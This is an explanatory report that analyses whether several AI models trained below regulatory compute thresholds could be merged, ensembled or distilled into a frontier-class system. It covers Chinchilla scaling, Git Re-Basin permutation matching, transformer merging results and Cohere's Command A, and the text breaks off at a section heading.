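# Combining AI models trained below a compute threshold into a frontier-class system

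## Compute thresholds and what a combination of models would have to achieve

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a law or proposed agreement places extra duties on an AI model's developer or forbids the training. The first appeared in an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked. The European Union adopted another in its AI Act in 2024, and California followed in 2025. All of these thresholds are based on the observation that models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. Regulators can therefore use a single number, which a developer can calculate before training starts, to identify the models most in need of scrutiny.

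Such a threshold applies, at least initially, to one model at a time. A developer who stays under it may still train many models, and there are several known ways to combine them into one system. If such a system could equal the best single models of its time, a limit on single training runs would restrict developers much less than its number suggests, unless the rule also added related runs together.

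### How training works, and how to count it

A language model is a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. In pretraining, the first and general stage, the developer runs trillions of tokens through the network in batches, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that came next. Error is usually measured by the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over the text, so a lower loss is better. Post-training then includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model's answers are scored and the weights are adjusted to make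 high-scoring answers more likely.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. (Chip speeds come in FLOP per second, which causes endless confusion; *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled.) A rule of thumb gives the total for pretraining:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

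The six comes from about two operations per parameter to process a token, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Six times 70 billion times 1.4 trillion is about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. That is within a few percent of 5.76 × 10^23, the paper's figure for the training budget of an older model, Gopher, which Chinchilla was meant to match.

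### The thresholds

Three compute figures matter here, spaced a factor of ten apart. For scale, the last column compares each with the compute used to train Chinchilla, a large model for 2022.

| Threshold | Where it stands | What follows above it | Relative to Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | A proposed international halt to frontier AI development | A ban on the training run | 1.7 times |
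| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | A presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to evaluate the model, secure it and report incidents | 17 times |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 | Publication and reporting duties for the developer | 170 times |

The rules differ in what they count towards these totals.

Developers have already passed all three thresholds. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, and two above 10^26. Meta's Llama 3 405B, whose weights anyone can download, is over the EU threshold; Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* cites an Austrian regulator's estimate of 3.8 × 10^25. The first model above 10^26 was probably xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch, a nonprofit that keeps the largest public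 database of training runs, expected around 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027.

### Why training compute, and where the proxy has weakened

Legislators use FLOP as a proxy for danger because they are hard to do without and easy to count. A developer can estimate the number before a run begins, and an auditor can check it afterwards. The cost of a very large run also keeps small firms and universities out of the rule's reach. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* makes this case at length but still calls the threshold a filter that should trigger a closer look. One reason for caution is that compute predicts loss much better than it predicts what a model can do. Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, but abilities sometimes appear suddenly. The models that led up to GPT-3, for example, scored near zero on arithmetic until about 2 × 10^22 FLOP and then improved quickly.

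The proxy worked best when nearly all the compute went into one activity. A 2025 post by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's AI policy newsletter estimated that pretraining took up 90 to 99 percent of training compute while the EU was drafting its AI Act. Developers have since found uses of compute that add more capability per FLOP. The post's main example is reasoning training, a form of post-training that teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. On GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48 percent and its o1 model scored 77 percent. Epoch guesses that o1 was GPT-4o with more thinking time per question and an added round of reasoning training, which used less than a tenth of the compute of the original pretraining.

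Other compute is not counted at all. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", and a rule that covers only the student's training run leaves out all the compute used for the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with about 3 percent of the compute. The same model also performs better with web search or a coding environment, and training FLOP do not measure that improvement.

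Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that in 2025 Grok 4, pretrained on more data than any model before it, did not seem markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. It also reports that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, a first for a main GPT release. Compute and capability are still linked, but these cases mean that a system can be frontier-class, in the sense of matching the best single models of its date across a broad range of tasks, without using as much training compute as the largest of them.

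### The size of the gap

In September 2026, Epoch AI's summary of its findings still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That equals the combined compute of 50 runs at the EU threshold, 500 at the limit in the proposed halt, or five at California's threshold.

These figures probably understate the distance to the largest models now in use. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* shows the institute testing Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, but no comparably reliable estimate of training compute seems to be public for these or the other closed models of 2026, only guesses. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, assigns 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP to a model that its author takes to be "probably Mythos 5", from Anthropic. That would equal the compute of 130 training runs of 10^25 FLOP, or 1,300 of 10^24. Epoch's estimate that frontier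 training compute grows about fivefold a year also suggests a larger distance, since one year of that growth from Grok 4 gives 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

Matching the training compute of a frontier model would therefore take between 50 and a few hundred runs at the EU limit, though even 50 may be too high if the standard is GPT-5 rather than Grok 4. This count assumes that training compute adds up across models, but it mostly doesn't, so a developer with the chips and time for that many runs could still fall short of a frontier-class system.

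### Why ten small runs are not one large run

The best-known tool for seeing this is the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published with Chinchilla in 2022. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the final loss L to the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the unpredictability of text itself, and no model can get below it. The second term is the penalty for the network's finite size, and the third is the penalty for training it on a finite amount of text. Since compute is 6ND, a developer with a fixed compute budget C can reduce one penalty only by increasing the other. Substituting D = C / 6N and setting the derivative to zero gives the best split, which satisfies αA / N^α = βB / D^β. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that because α and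 β are close to each other, the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes as the budget grows. It stays near 20, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a network about three times as large on about three times as much text.

The constants of 2022 were wrong, though. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper and refitted the curve. The published values implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted both the paper's other two methods and the way Chinchilla had in fact been trained. A lead author of the original paper confirmed the cause: the fitting routine averaged errors where it should have summed them, and so stopped too early. Rounding in the printed constants made things worse. The corrected formula is

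L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

Now take a budget of 10^25 FLOP and spend it in two ways.

| | One run of 10^25 | Ten runs of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 312 billion | 96 billion in each model |
| Tokens | 5.3 trillion | 1.7 trillion for each model |
| Loss | 1.91 | 1.96 for each model |

The small runs give the developer ten models, each with a loss of 1.96. A hundred small runs would give a hundred models with the same loss, because the formula has no term for the number of other models. The large run's loss is 0.05 lower, which is more significant than it looks because most of the loss is a floor that training cannot remove. The large run removes a third of the reducible loss that remains in each small model, and it gives the correct answer about 5 percent more probability on a typical token. With the uncorrected constants, the losses are 1.84 for the large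 run and 1.90 for the small ones, so the correction raises both losses without changing the conclusion.

Together, the ten small models have about 960 billion parameters and were trained on 17 trillion tokens, three times the large model's totals. But each small model has only about 96 billion parameters and was trained on only 1.7 trillion tokens. Compute is a product of model size and data, and splitting a training run among smaller models reduces both for each model.

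Separately trained models are also likely to repeat much of one another's work. Ten models trained on the same text, or on ten samples of the same web, will each spend much of their training learning the same grammar, common facts and ordinary arithmetic. Giving each model a different body of text should reduce the overlap, though all of the texts will contain the basics of a language. The amount of duplication has to be measured, since it can't be calculated from the formula.

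These numbers are only illustrative. The fitted models had at most about 16 billion parameters, so both columns extrapolate far beyond the data, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the Chinchilla formula's predictions get worse the further it is extrapolated in compute. Developers also deliberately depart from the 20-token ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the ratio only minimises loss for a given training budget, and that a smaller model trained on far more tokens per parameter is cheaper to run. Lower running costs would matter especially to a developer who plans to run many models at once.

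### Four ways of combining, two comparisons

None of this proves that ten models at 1.96 must stay at 1.96 when combined. There are four main ways to combine them.

- Model merging combines the weights of several networks into one network of the same size, usually by averaging them.
- A mixture of experts keeps several sub-networks side by side inside a larger network, where a learned router picks a few of them for each token.
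- Distillation, with several teachers, trains one student on the outputs of them all.
- An ensemble leaves the models separate and combines their answers each time someone uses the system, at the price of more inference compute (the FLOP spent on running a model, as opposed to training it).

Any of these can be judged by two comparisons that are easily confused. To pass the best-member comparison, the combination must outperform the strongest model in it. To pass the pooled-compute comparison, it must match one model trained with the summed compute of all its parts. In the example above, a combination of the ten small models passes the best-member comparison if its loss is below 1.96, but passes the pooled-compute comparison only if its loss is 1.91 or lower. A loss of 1.94 would be an improvement over the small models, but training one model with the same 10^25 FLOP would give a better result.

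The ensemble shows why the lower bar can be easy. Suppose the ten models each give their probabilities for the next token and the system takes the average. Because the negative logarithm is a convex function, the loss of the averaged prediction can never be higher than the average of the ten separate losses, and it is strictly lower wherever the models disagree about the correct token. Ten equally good models that differ at all will therefore beat each of their members on loss. Ten identical models will gain nothing, which is the point about duplicated learning in its purest form. And if one member is much better than the rest, the guarantee is worth little, since the average of the ten losses may be well above the loss of the best. (All this concerns loss. Benchmarks that score whole answers come with no such guarantee.)

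The two comparisons also have different legal implications. If a combination beats its best member, a threshold applied to each model separately will somewhat underestimate the capability of the whole. Developers could avoid the threshold without losing capability only if the combination also matched a single model trained with the pooled compute. In that case, 50 runs just under the EU limit would produce a system as capable as one run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. This second comparison is more expensive because someone has to train the single large model as well.

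### Efficiency gains are a separate cause

Models trained under a fixed threshold get better every year even if nobody combines them. Researchers find better training methods, network designs and ways of selecting data, so the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites an older estimate that algorithmic progress doubles the effective training budget every nine months. At that rate, the effective budget grows tenfold in two and a half years. In a little over four years, a single run of 10^25 FLOP would match what 5 × 10^26 FLOP achieves with today's methods, and a run of 10^24 FLOP would match it in just under seven. It is uncertain whether the rate still holds, and a single rate may be the wrong way to summarize progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, points out that some advances, such as those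 that made long inputs practical, made new uses possible, but it does not say how much these advances are worth.

Post-training belongs in the same category. According to the same article, many techniques applied after pretraining improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and a few improve it as much as a twentyfold increase would.

It is easy to mistake these gains for gains from combining. If a system merged from small models in 2026 beats a large model from 2024, the merging may have contributed nothing, since each small model may beat the large one on its own. The best-member comparison avoids this mistake because the members and the combination share the same date and methods. The pooled-compute comparison avoids it only if the single large model is as recent as the members and was post-trained with the same care. If nobody has trained such a model and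 evaluators use an older one instead, the result overstates the benefit of combining.

Efficiency gains alone also do not bring models trained below the threshold up to the frontier. The developers of the largest models use the same improvements, and their compute budgets have been growing about fivefold a year while the threshold stays fixed.

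## Git Re-Basin: averaging networks that were trained separately

Averaging the corresponding weights of two networks takes less compute than any other way of combining them. If the networks were trained separately, the result is usually useless. A network with only two hidden units, which compute the intermediate values between input and output, shows why. Each hidden unit multiplies the input by an incoming weight and passes on the result, or zero if the result is negative. The network then multiplies each unit's output by an outgoing weight and adds the two products.

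| | Unit 1 (in, out) | Unit 2 (in, out) | Output for 3 | Output for −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | 3 | −3 |
| Network B | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | 3 | −3 |
| Average of A and B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Network A has two hidden units, one for positive numbers and one for negative numbers, and returns whatever number it receives. Network B is A with those units in the opposite order, so it computes the same thing. Averaging the two networks' weights pairs A's unit for positive numbers with B's unit for negative ones, so every weight in the average is zero and the averaged network outputs zero for every input. If someone swaps B's units back before averaging, the result is A again.

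Permutation symmetry is the name for this freedom to reorder a network's hidden units without changing what it computes. In a larger network, W_1 is the matrix of weights leading into a hidden layer, b_1 the constants added there, and W_2 the matrix leading out. For any permutation matrix P (a matrix that only reorders), the replacement

W_1′ = P W_1,  b_1′ = P b_1,  W_2′ = W_2 Pᵀ

leaves the function unchanged, because the second reordering undoes the first. A layer of 512 units has about 10^1166 possible orders. For ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, put the number at 10^55109. Training starts from random weights, so the order in which a run's units end up is an accident, and two runs will practically never agree on it.

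### One basin or many

To test whether two networks A and B are compatible, researchers follow the straight line between their weights, (1 − λ)Θ_A + λΘ_B, where Θ stands for all the weights of a network and λ runs from 0 to 1. At λ = 0.5 this is the plain average. The loss barrier is the worst rise in loss along the way:

barrier = max over λ of L((1 − λ)Θ_A + λΘ_B) − ½ (L(Θ_A) + L(Θ_B))

In the toy example, with squared error on the inputs 3 and −3, the barrier is 9. Two networks have linear mode connectivity if their barrier is about zero, so that every weighted average of them performs about as well as they do. The barrier can't fall below zero, because the line includes its end points. It therefore measures any damage from averaging, but not any improvement.

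In 2021 Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured, roughly, that the units of most networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (the standard training algorithm) can be reordered so that no barrier remains between any two of the networks. Researchers often picture the loss as a landscape over all possible weights, with trained networks at the bottom of valleys, or basins. On this view, the landscape has one basin, repeated an astronomical number of times with the units in different orders.

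The restriction to networks from ordinary training matters. Ainsworth and colleagues built two tiny networks by hand that both classify points on a square perfectly. One checks the vertical coordinate in its first layer and the horizontal coordinate in its second, and the other checks them in the opposite order. None of the four possible reorderings connects the two networks.

The conjecture also covers a whole set of networks at once, which is a stronger claim than that any two can be matched. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) separates several weaker and stronger versions, and shows that the formal conjecture has the odd consequence that chains of straight low-loss segments would already have to join the networks before any reordering. The version about sets is the relevant one for combining fifty training runs, but it is close to impossible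 to refute because nobody can search 10^55109 orders for one that works.

### How Git Re-Basin finds the right order

Ainsworth and colleagues proposed three ways to match the units of B to those of A.

Activation matching runs the same training examples through both networks, records how strongly each unit responds to each example, and pairs units across the two networks so that the squared differences between their responses are as small as possible. Each layer is a separate linear assignment problem, like giving each of 512 workers one of 512 jobs at the lowest total cost, and fast exact algorithms for such problems have existed for decades.

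Weight matching needs no data. It looks for the reordering that makes B's weights as similar as possible to A's, by maximising

⟨W_1ᴬ, P_1 W_1ᴮ⟩ + ⟨W_2ᴬ, P_2 W_2ᴮ P_1ᵀ⟩ + … + ⟨W_Lᴬ, W_Lᴮ P_{L−1}ᵀ⟩

where the angle brackets mean "multiply the corresponding entries of the two matrices and add everything up". Each permutation appears in two neighbouring terms, because reordering a layer changes both the weights into it and the weights out of it. The layers therefore depend on each other, and the exact problem is NP-hard: nobody knows an algorithm that solves large cases in reasonable time. But if all the permutations except one stay fixed, what remains is an ordinary assignment problem. The algorithm solves that for one layer, moves to another in random order, and repeats until nothing changes. It has to stop eventually, since every change raises the total and there are only finitely many orders.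 For ResNet50 this took 33 seconds on a single graphics processor.

The repeated passes are essential. Two networks, A and B, might have identical first-layer weights, while A's later layers use only the first unit and B's use only the second. A method that goes through the layers once, from the input upward, would leave the units in their original order because the first layers already match, and the averaged network would return about half the correct value. Weight matching also compares the later layers, so it swaps the units. When Ainsworth and colleagues limited their algorithm to one pass on ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes), the accuracy of the merged ResNet50 fell from 51 percent to about 7.

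The third method learns the order by training. It keeps an unconstrained set of weights as a stand-in for the reordered B. At each step it finds the true reordering of B closest to the stand-in, averages that with A, and measures the average's loss on training data. It then adjusts the stand-in as though the search for the closest reordering had not happened, a technique called a straight-through estimator. This method gives the lowest barriers but needs by far the most computation, and its advantage over weight matching was smaller than one might expect.

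Git Re-Basin also describes MergeMany, a procedure for merging more than two networks. It takes one network at a time, reorders its units to match the average of all the others, and repeats this until no order changes. It then averages all the networks to produce the merged one.

### Where the barrier vanished

All three methods removed the barrier between small networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the result depended on width, the number of units per layer. ResNet20 networks of ordinary width kept a clear barrier after weight matching. As Ainsworth and colleagues widened the networks, the barrier shrank, and in the widest it disappeared. They were the first to show this for two separately trained ResNets. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, describe the required widths as 16 to 32 times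 the baseline.

Making every layer 16 times wider multiplies the number of weights between two layers by 256, and training compute rises in proportion if the amount of data stays the same. Ainsworth and colleagues suspect that whether averaging works depends on the network's width relative to the difficulty of the data. If so, a large model might already be wide enough for one task and too narrow for another.

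Networks of ordinary width merged poorly on ImageNet. Weight matching lowered the barrier between two ResNet50 networks by 67 percent compared with plain averaging, and the merged network classified 51.01 percent of the images correctly, compared with 1.38 percent for OT-Fusion, an earlier matching method. A ResNet50 trained in the usual way gets about three-quarters right, so the merged network was much worse than either of the original networks.

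The method also fails for networks early in training, for some learning rates, and for ConvNeXt, an image architecture that has few permutation symmetries to exploit.

### Does the merged network beat its parents?

A zero barrier doesn't show whether the merged network is better than the best of its parents. One test in *Git Re-Basin* bears directly on this question because the two parents were trained on different data. Ainsworth and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into two halves. One half held 20 percent of the examples from classes 0 to 49 and 80 percent of those from classes 50 to 99, and the other half held the rest. They trained a ResNet20 on each half and merged the two networks by weight matching.

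On the combined test set, the merged network had a lower loss than either parent. It was also better calibrated, meaning its stated probabilities better matched how often it was right, but its accuracy was not competitive. The lower loss seems to come largely from the better calibration, which reduces the loss even when the chosen answers are no better.

The same experiment comes fairly close to comparing the merged network with a single network trained using both parents' compute. Ainsworth and colleagues also trained a network on the full dataset, which has twice as many examples as each parent's share. With the same number of passes, this training would take about as much compute as training both parents. The merged network performed worse than the one trained on the full dataset, and worse than an ensemble of the two parents, which uses twice the merged network's memory and compute.

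MergeMany's results show the same difference between loss and accuracy. Five networks trained on MNIST had test losses between 0.111 and 0.153, and merging them produced a network with a loss of 0.073. That is 34 percent lower than the best original network's loss; the published figure of 43 percent is relative to the average. The merged network's accuracy was 98.31 percent, below that of all five original networks, which ranged from 98.54 to 98.71 percent. All five had fitted their training data perfectly, and averaging seems to have removed some of their overconfidence and a little of their ability to classify digits.

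Mixing aligned networks can improve accuracy, but the gains are tiny. Kiss and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-20 networks at each of several widths, aligned them in pairs, and tested mixtures weighted heavily towards one network instead of equal averages. At 16 times the ordinary width, a mixture of about 90 percent of one network and 10 percent of the other was on average 0.18 percentage points more accurate than the first network alone, whose accuracy was around 94.5 percent. Choosing the best mixture on the test set raised the gain to 0.23 points, but this method overstates the benefit. Moving the first network's weights in a random direction gave no gain, so the improvement depends on the other trained network. Without alignment, the 90/10 mixture was slightly less accurate than the first network alone.

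So a merged network can pass the best-member comparison on loss, and can narrowly pass it on accuracy if it stays close to one parent. These results are all for image classifiers that are tiny compared with models near a compute threshold.

### Transformers have more symmetries than reordering

Language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. Some layers are feed-forward layers with ordinary hidden units. Others consist of attention heads, which move information between tokens.

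Verma and Elbayad (2024), in *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, applied permutation matching to five versions of BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. The five had the same architecture and were trained on the same data, but from different random starting points. Matching hidden units in the feed-forward layers posed no special problem. For attention, they found the best pairing of units within every possible pair of heads, then used the results to match one model's heads to the other's.

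The barrier stayed high. It was 4.31 when the feed-forward layers were matched and the attention weights were simply averaged, and 3.71 when the attention heads were matched as well. A rise of 3.71 in loss divides the probability that a model gives to the correct word by about 40. Even after matching, the average correlation between paired units was at most 0.3. After fine-tuning on eight language-understanding tasks, matching lowered the barrier for six and raised it for two.

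Part of the difficulty comes from the residual stream. Every layer adds to this same list of numbers, so a single permutation has to work for the whole network, whereas each feed-forward layer can have its own. When Verma and Elbayad merged only the parts connected to the residual stream, the barrier was 4.95 with the original order and at least 7.34 with every permutation they computed.

Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, argued that reordering was too narrow a class of changes. Before a layer reads the residual stream, a normalisation step rescales the stream's list of numbers to a standard length. Rotation doesn't change that length, so the entire stream can be rotated, making each coordinate a blend of the old ones, as long as the neighbouring weight matrices undo the rotation. Attention allows a wider class of changes, because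 a head's attention scores depend only on the product of two weight matrices, and multiplying the first by any invertible matrix M and the second by its inverse leaves that product the same. Their framework has four nested classes of change: permutations, semi-permutations (which can also split a unit's contribution in fixed proportions), rotations and reflections, and general invertible maps.

The method starts from weight matching and then trains the transformations to lower the loss of mixtures near the midpoint. For small image transformers on CIFAR-10, this reduced the barrier from 1.69 to zero, while a version that could only permute the residual stream reduced it only to 0.45. For two six-layer GPT-2-style language models, the barrier was 4.35 with plain averaging, 1.57 with weight matching and 0.41 with the full method. Training the transformations took a quarter of a pass through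 the data, compared with five passes for each parent, so alignment takes a few percent of the compute of a training run.

### The largest language models merged so far

*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) applies this approach to models that other people had pretrained. Its main change is to transform both networks instead of only one. Each network gets its own trainable rotations and invertible maps, which are trained to lower the loss at random points along the whole line between the two networks. Both sets of changes could always be combined and applied to one network with the same mathematical result, but training them separately finds better solutions. The main comparison uses pairs of models from Pythia, a family of open language models, and measures the barrier on Wikipedia text.

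| Parameters in each model | Plain averaging | Weight matching | Method of Theus and colleagues | Method of Li and Shen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 9.89 | 8.17 | 1.26 | 0.86 |
| 160 million | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| 410 million | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 1 billion | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

Weight matching worked well on wide image networks but does not help here, and for the two largest pairs it gives worse results than plain averaging. Nearly all of the improvement comes from training the transformations.

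The barrier of 0.18 that Li and Shen call "near-zero" is small next to 6.28 but large compared with the gains from scaling. In the Chinchilla example, ten times the compute lowered the loss by 0.05, and a barrier of 0.23 would raise it by several times that amount. (The texts differ, so the comparison is rough.) The barrier is measured at the worst point on the line, and a developer could pick a better one. For the 160-million pair, perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, reaches 82.5 at its worst and is 73.3 at the midpoint. Working back from the barrier gives an average of about 69 for the two parents. Even the midpoint therefore predicts text less well than the better parent, so it fails the best-member comparison on loss, which the image networks passed.

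The largest independently pretrained language models merged this way seem to be Pythia 6.9B and OLMo-7B, also in Li and Shen's experiments. The barrier stays low for Pythia 6.9B but is much higher for OLMo-7B, an open model from a different developer. Size alone evidently doesn't determine whether two models can be merged, and Li and Shen suggest that training data, starting weights and the course of training all matter. Both models used far less compute than any threshold under discussion. Pythia 6.9B was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb took 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, an eightieth of the lowest threshold. OLMo-7B used something like 10^23 FLOP.

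Li and Shen's method mainly suits models with the same architecture, dimensions and tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), which a developer can easily arrange by planning all the runs in advance. However, *Model Merging* (2026) describes merging large models from different pretraining corpora as largely unsolved, because the models' internal representations have to match in meaning as well as in form. This makes it harder to reduce duplicated learning by giving each run its own texts.

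Commercial merges mostly avoid the matching problem by starting every model from the same base, as Cohere did for Command A. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) lists two settings in which straight low-loss paths between networks commonly appear: when the networks share their early training, and when their symmetries have been aligned.

### What a perfect match would leave

If better methods removed every barrier, separately trained networks could be averaged without harm, but the average would not be more capable. In the toy example, the barrier between A and B is exactly zero after the swap, and their average is A. Ainsworth and colleagues applied a random reordering to larger networks, and weight matching recovered it in three or four passes. Averaging those matched copies would likewise add nothing to what one copy had learned.

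Separately trained networks differ, so their average could in principle contain more information than any one of them, but it has to fit that information in the same number of weights. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of how much this limits the average. For this estimate, we use the ten small models from the earlier Chinchilla example, each trained on its own 1.7 trillion tokens. We assume, very generously, that their average is as good as one network of the same 96 billion parameters trained on all 17 trillion tokens.

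| Predicted loss | Ten models | A hundred models |
|---|---|---|
| Each model alone | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Ideal average, one parent's size | 1.92 | 1.90 |
| One run with the summed compute | 1.91 | 1.88 |

With ten models, the ideal average does almost as well as a single model trained with the pooled compute, because training 96 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens also takes 10^25 FLOP, though it divides that compute less well between model size and text. With a hundred models, the fixed size becomes a limit. The formula gives a network of 96 billion parameters a loss of 1.89 even with unlimited text, so no average of that size could reach the 1.88 of the single large run, however good the matching.

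No experiment so far has come close to this ideal. On CIFAR-100, the parent networks were trained on different data, and the merged network performed worse than one trained on all of it. In most of the other experiments, the parents had the same or nearly the same data, so averaging could at most smooth out random differences between training runs.

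## Command A: merging specialists that share a base model

*Command A* (2025) gives a detailed account of merging models that share a base. It is the technical report for a 111-billion-parameter model of the same name from Cohere, a Canadian AI company.

Cohere pretrained one base model and fine-tuned it to follow instructions. It then trained six specialists from that model on example answers, one each for code, mathematics, safety, multilingual work, answering from retrieved documents, and long inputs. It merged the six into one model. From the merged model it trained six new specialists with reinforcement learning and related methods, and merged those too. Cohere trained the final merged model further, in a stage called polishing, to improve its style and repair damage from merging.

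Each merge was a weighted average of the specialists' parameters. Cohere's engineers searched for the proportions by hand, giving a specialist a larger share when the merged model lagged in that specialist's field, and then trying small variations. Averaging takes little computation, but Cohere tracked about 500 metrics, so evaluating the candidates took most of the effort. The main attraction was that six teams could work in parallel, each with its own data and training methods.

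### Why copies of one model can be averaged

The specialists keep the base model's ordering of hidden units, and fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so averaging combines units that still have similar functions. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) compared pairs of networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights and generally found no loss barrier between them. Some points on the line between two networks' weights performed slightly better than either network.

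*Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a method. Developers usually fine-tune a model many times with different settings and keep only the best version. Wortsman and colleagues averaged the versions instead. They fine-tuned CLIP, an image model, 72 times for ImageNet. The best version classified 80.38 percent of the test images correctly, and the average of all 72 classified 79.97 percent correctly.

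A "greedy soup" did better, scoring 81.03 percent. The procedure ranks the models by accuracy on held-out examples, starts with the best, and adds each of the others to the average only if accuracy on those examples doesn't fall. On five harder test sets, including sketches and unusual photographs, the greedy soup averaged 50.75 percent, compared with 47.83 for the best single model. With a much larger image model, the gain on ImageNet was smaller, from 90.78 to 90.94 percent.

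The greedy soup outperforms its best member, narrowly on ordinary images and more clearly on unusual ones. A greedy ensemble of the CLIP models reached 81.90 percent on ImageNet but, as is usual for ensembles, needed more compute at inference.

### Task vectors and conflicting changes

All 72 versions of CLIP had learned the same task. Specialists in different fields may need to change the same weight in opposite directions. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced a convenient way to describe this. A task vector is the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base, τ_i = θ_i − θ_base, and a merge adds a weighted sum of these differences to the base:

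θ_merged = θ_base + λ_1 τ_1 + λ_2 τ_2 + … + λ_n τ_n

If every λ is 1/n, this is the plain average of the specialists. If the λ's differ but sum to 1, it is the kind of weighted average Cohere used.

Suppose a code specialist and a safety specialist have changed three weights of their base as follows.

| Change from the base | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code specialist | +0.5 | +0.6 | −0.1 |
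| Safety specialist | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.5 |
| Plain average | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| TIES | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.5 |

The specialists' changes to the first weight are in the same direction, and the average is a reasonable compromise. Their changes to the second are in opposite directions, so most of both is lost and the average is only +0.1. On the third, one change is large and the other is small and may be noise from training, but averaging them reduces the large change by more than half.

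*TIES-Merging* (2023) deals with these two problems in order. First it sets the smallest changes in each task vector to zero, which here removes the −0.1. Then it adds up the remaining changes to each weight and uses the sign of the sum as the direction for that weight. For the second weight the sum is +0.2, so the direction is positive. Finally it averages only the changes that point in that direction. The method keeps the code specialist's +0.6 in full but drops the safety specialist's change to that weight, so some of the safety training may be lost.

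Cohere tried task vectors and another more complex method on Command A and found no significant improvement over weighted averaging. It dealt with conflicts between specialists mainly during training. Engineers made test merges with one specialist left out to find which ones were damaging the others, then added a little data from the other fields to each specialist's training. Even small differences in how the specialists formatted their answers could cause problems. Cohere concluded that consistency between specialists mattered more than making each one as good as possible.

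### What Command A's specialists lost and gained

Merging lowered scores by an average of 1.8 percent relative to the specialists. Most metrics stayed within 2.5 percent of the best specialist's score, and a few rose. Code scores fell the most. A short round of fine-tuning at a low learning rate then brought many metrics back to or above the specialists' level.

The *Command A* report also compares the code specialist with the finished model, after polishing.

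| Test | Code specialist | Finished Command A |
|---|---|---|
| Translating COBOL, an old business language, into Python | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Writing COBOL | 29.8 | 25.3 |
| Database queries (Spider, development set) | 85.5 | 79.5 |
| Short Python programs (MBPP+) | 87.0 | 86.2 |
| Competition-style problems (LiveCodeBench) | 24.9 | 26.9 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 23.4 | 26.8 |
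| Editing code in several languages (Aider Polyglot) | 8.9 | 14.7 |

The specialist was still clearly better than the finished model in COBOL and on this set of database queries. The finished model was better at editing existing code, which Cohere had not trained for specifically. Other specialists may have contributed to that, but the finished model had also received more training, so the improvement can't be attributed to the merge alone.

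Human annotators judged the merged model much more favourably after polishing. Counting ties as half a win, its win rate against OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 30 to 46.8 percent on code and from 43.2 to 50.4 percent on general questions.

Command A was strong for its size but not frontier-class, even by the standards of early 2025. It scored 50.8 percent on GPQA, a set of science questions, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65.0 percent. Annotators gave it a win rate of 30.7 percent against GPT-4.5 Preview on reasoning.

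### More specialists and larger models

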